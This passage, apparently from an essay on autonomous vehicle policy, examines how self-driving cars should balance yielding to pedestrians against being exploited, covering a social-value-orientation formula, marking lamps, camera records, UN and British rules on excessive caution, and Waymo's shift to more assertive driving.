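Engineers can also build a limit into the car's planning software. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much someone cares about other people's gains compared with his own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, review ways to model how drivers interact, including research that measures whether people are altruistic, prosocial, egoistic or competitive. A common way to give a car such an orientation is to choose an angle, φ, and have the car pick the action with the highest value of

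*U* = *S* cos φ + *R* sin φ,

where *S* is the payoff to the car's own side and *R* is the payoff to the other road user.

At 0° the car counts only its own payoff. At 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, which minimises total harm if the payoffs measure harm. At 90° it counts only the other person's payoff, which is maximal altruism. At a negative angle it would be competitive, accepting a loss to leave the other person worse off.

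Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds if a lone car let him cross, and the car would lose 8. The car gives way if 10 sin φ is greater than 8 cos φ, which is true at any angle above about 39°. If five more cars are waiting behind it and the software adds their delay to the car's own, the total loss is 48 seconds and the angle has to be above about 78°. The basic formula leaves out the queue, so engineers would have to add it. Otherwise the car might delay a full bus to let one person cross.

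A car set at 45° would let people exploit it only when they gained more than everyone else lost, so exploitation could not slow the street down overall. That is attractive, but it assumes the car knows how much each person's time is worth, and anyone who wants to cross can pretend to be in a hurry.

The angle also makes little difference once a person has stepped out. Even at 5°, a collision whose harm to him is scored at 1,000 counts for about 87 in the car's calculation, far more than the 8 seconds it would lose by braking, so it brakes. It should, but this means he gets his way at any sensible setting. The angle matters only while the two sides are still settling who goes first. At that stage the car should make its decision obvious. Wang and colleagues warn that a car that hesitates between yielding and passing can cause accidents or traffic jams.

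### Unmarked cars and camera records

Making self-driving cars look like other cars would protect them only while there were enough human drivers to keep people cautious. Even then, people could recognize many of the self-driving cars by their empty driver's seats.

Regulators may instead require self-driving cars to be marked. In October 2026 Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp to show that a car is driving itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The lamp would shine steadily at the front and rear. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was driving itself. Japan hopes the lamp will make the cars more acceptable and help with traffic enforcement, but it would also help anyone looking for a self-driving car to exploit. NHTSA has sponsored research on how drivers behave around labelled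 self-driving cars, because the effects of labelling them were unknown.

Self-driving cars record what happens around them, so companies could pass evidence of bad behaviour to the police. The car would then always brake, and a human official would decide afterwards whether anyone had done wrong. Unlike the car, the official would have time to find out whether someone was ill or confused.

But this works only if the behaviour is an offence. In Britain pedestrians may cross most roads wherever they like, so someone who steps out to save time has usually broken no law. Thousands of cars reporting on passers-by would also amount to mass surveillance. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen, in China, has tested face recognition to send fines to jaywalkers. Using the recordings only for serious cases, such as a driver who forces a car off the road or men who trap a passenger and threaten her,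 would be easier to defend.

### UN and British rules on excessive caution

Regulators already accept that a car can disrupt traffic too much. The draft of UN Regulation 185 included a requirement on unreasonable disruption of traffic, and officials have since been working out what it means. In April 2026 Britain proposed changes to the guidance on this requirement that would make clear that a car may join a motorway from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other road users have to adjust their speed. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, summarises the proposal.

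The requirement rules out only unreasonable disruption, so a car can still slow down outside a school. A manufacturer would find it harder to defend a car that stopped for every adult standing near a kerb. But Britain's examples all concern ordinary manoeuvres in traffic, and they do not show how long a car should wait while one pedestrian after another steps out.

*Automated vehicles* reports a respondent's warning that overcautious cars might provoke aggressive driving. This warning carries less weight because the respondent was discussing a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, and the government did not adopt the warning as its own view. The first of the draft principles also limits how assertive a car may be by requiring it to obey traffic law and the Highway Code.

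### Waymo's more assertive cars

By late 2025, Waymo had begun to make its cars less cautious. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that Waymo had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that Waymo had needed the change to expand in San Francisco.

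One man there told the newspaper that a Waymo car had started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing. This surprised him, and he guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. Riggs, who partly defended Waymo after the Santa Monica crash, saw a car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. The changes listed in electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) include shorter hesitations and quicker overtaking, but also illegal U-turns and failures to stop completely at stop signs.

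Only some of this behaviour limits how far the car gives way. A car that moves off promptly once a pedestrian is out of its way doesn't disadvantage him, though Waymo could have warned people who were used to the old behaviour. Creeping forward while someone is still in front of the car is more like the close approach that Camara and Fox explored, and it puts pressure on slow walkers who are crossing where they should. Illegal U-turns save the car time by putting other people at risk, which has nothing to do with resisting exploitation.

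It is hard to tell how much the new driving style contributed to the problems reported in 2026. In June, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services, even though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving. By August, Waymo was putting cars in 15 American cities, where they kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

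In November California banned the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Two days later it recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. These failures seem to have more to do with understanding instructions than with how readily the cars give way. The close calls are more relevant, but they would count against the new style only if they had become more frequent after the change.

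Waymo's crash record is somewhat reassuring. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's claim that, up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers and 82% fewer with cyclists. By June 2026, the figures for all its miles were 93% and 86%. Its cars had driven about four-fifths of those miles since January 2025, so a large rise in injury crashes would probably have shown up. But many of the miles came before the change in driving style, Waymo had expanded in the meantime, and the totals leave out near misses.

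### The child and the adult behind the vans

Under a limited policy, a car outside the school passes the parked vans at 15 mph or less and as far from them as the road allows, because a child may be behind them. If a child runs out, the car brakes as hard as it can, whether or not the child had a right to be in the road.

The car approaches slowly and brakes for the adult who knows it will, just as it does for the child. It cannot tell him from the child while the vans hide him, and it must try not to hit him once he appears. At that speed it can stop within a few metres, so he can step out almost whenever he likes. The company could change this only by making the car pass faster or brake less readily, and either would put the child in more danger.

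A limited policy of giving way can still reduce what a pedestrian gains by exploiting the car's caution. If he is standing in view on the kerb, the car drives slowly past and he waits a few seconds. If he steps out, it brakes in its lane and does not swerve into a van. Once he is clear, it moves off without waiting for others on the pavement who might want to cross. If he blocks the car as a prank, it can sound its horn, and the company can eventually call the police.

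He will probably still save a few seconds most mornings. If so many people do this that they hold up traffic, the council could put in a pedestrian crossing so that everyone knows whose turn it is.
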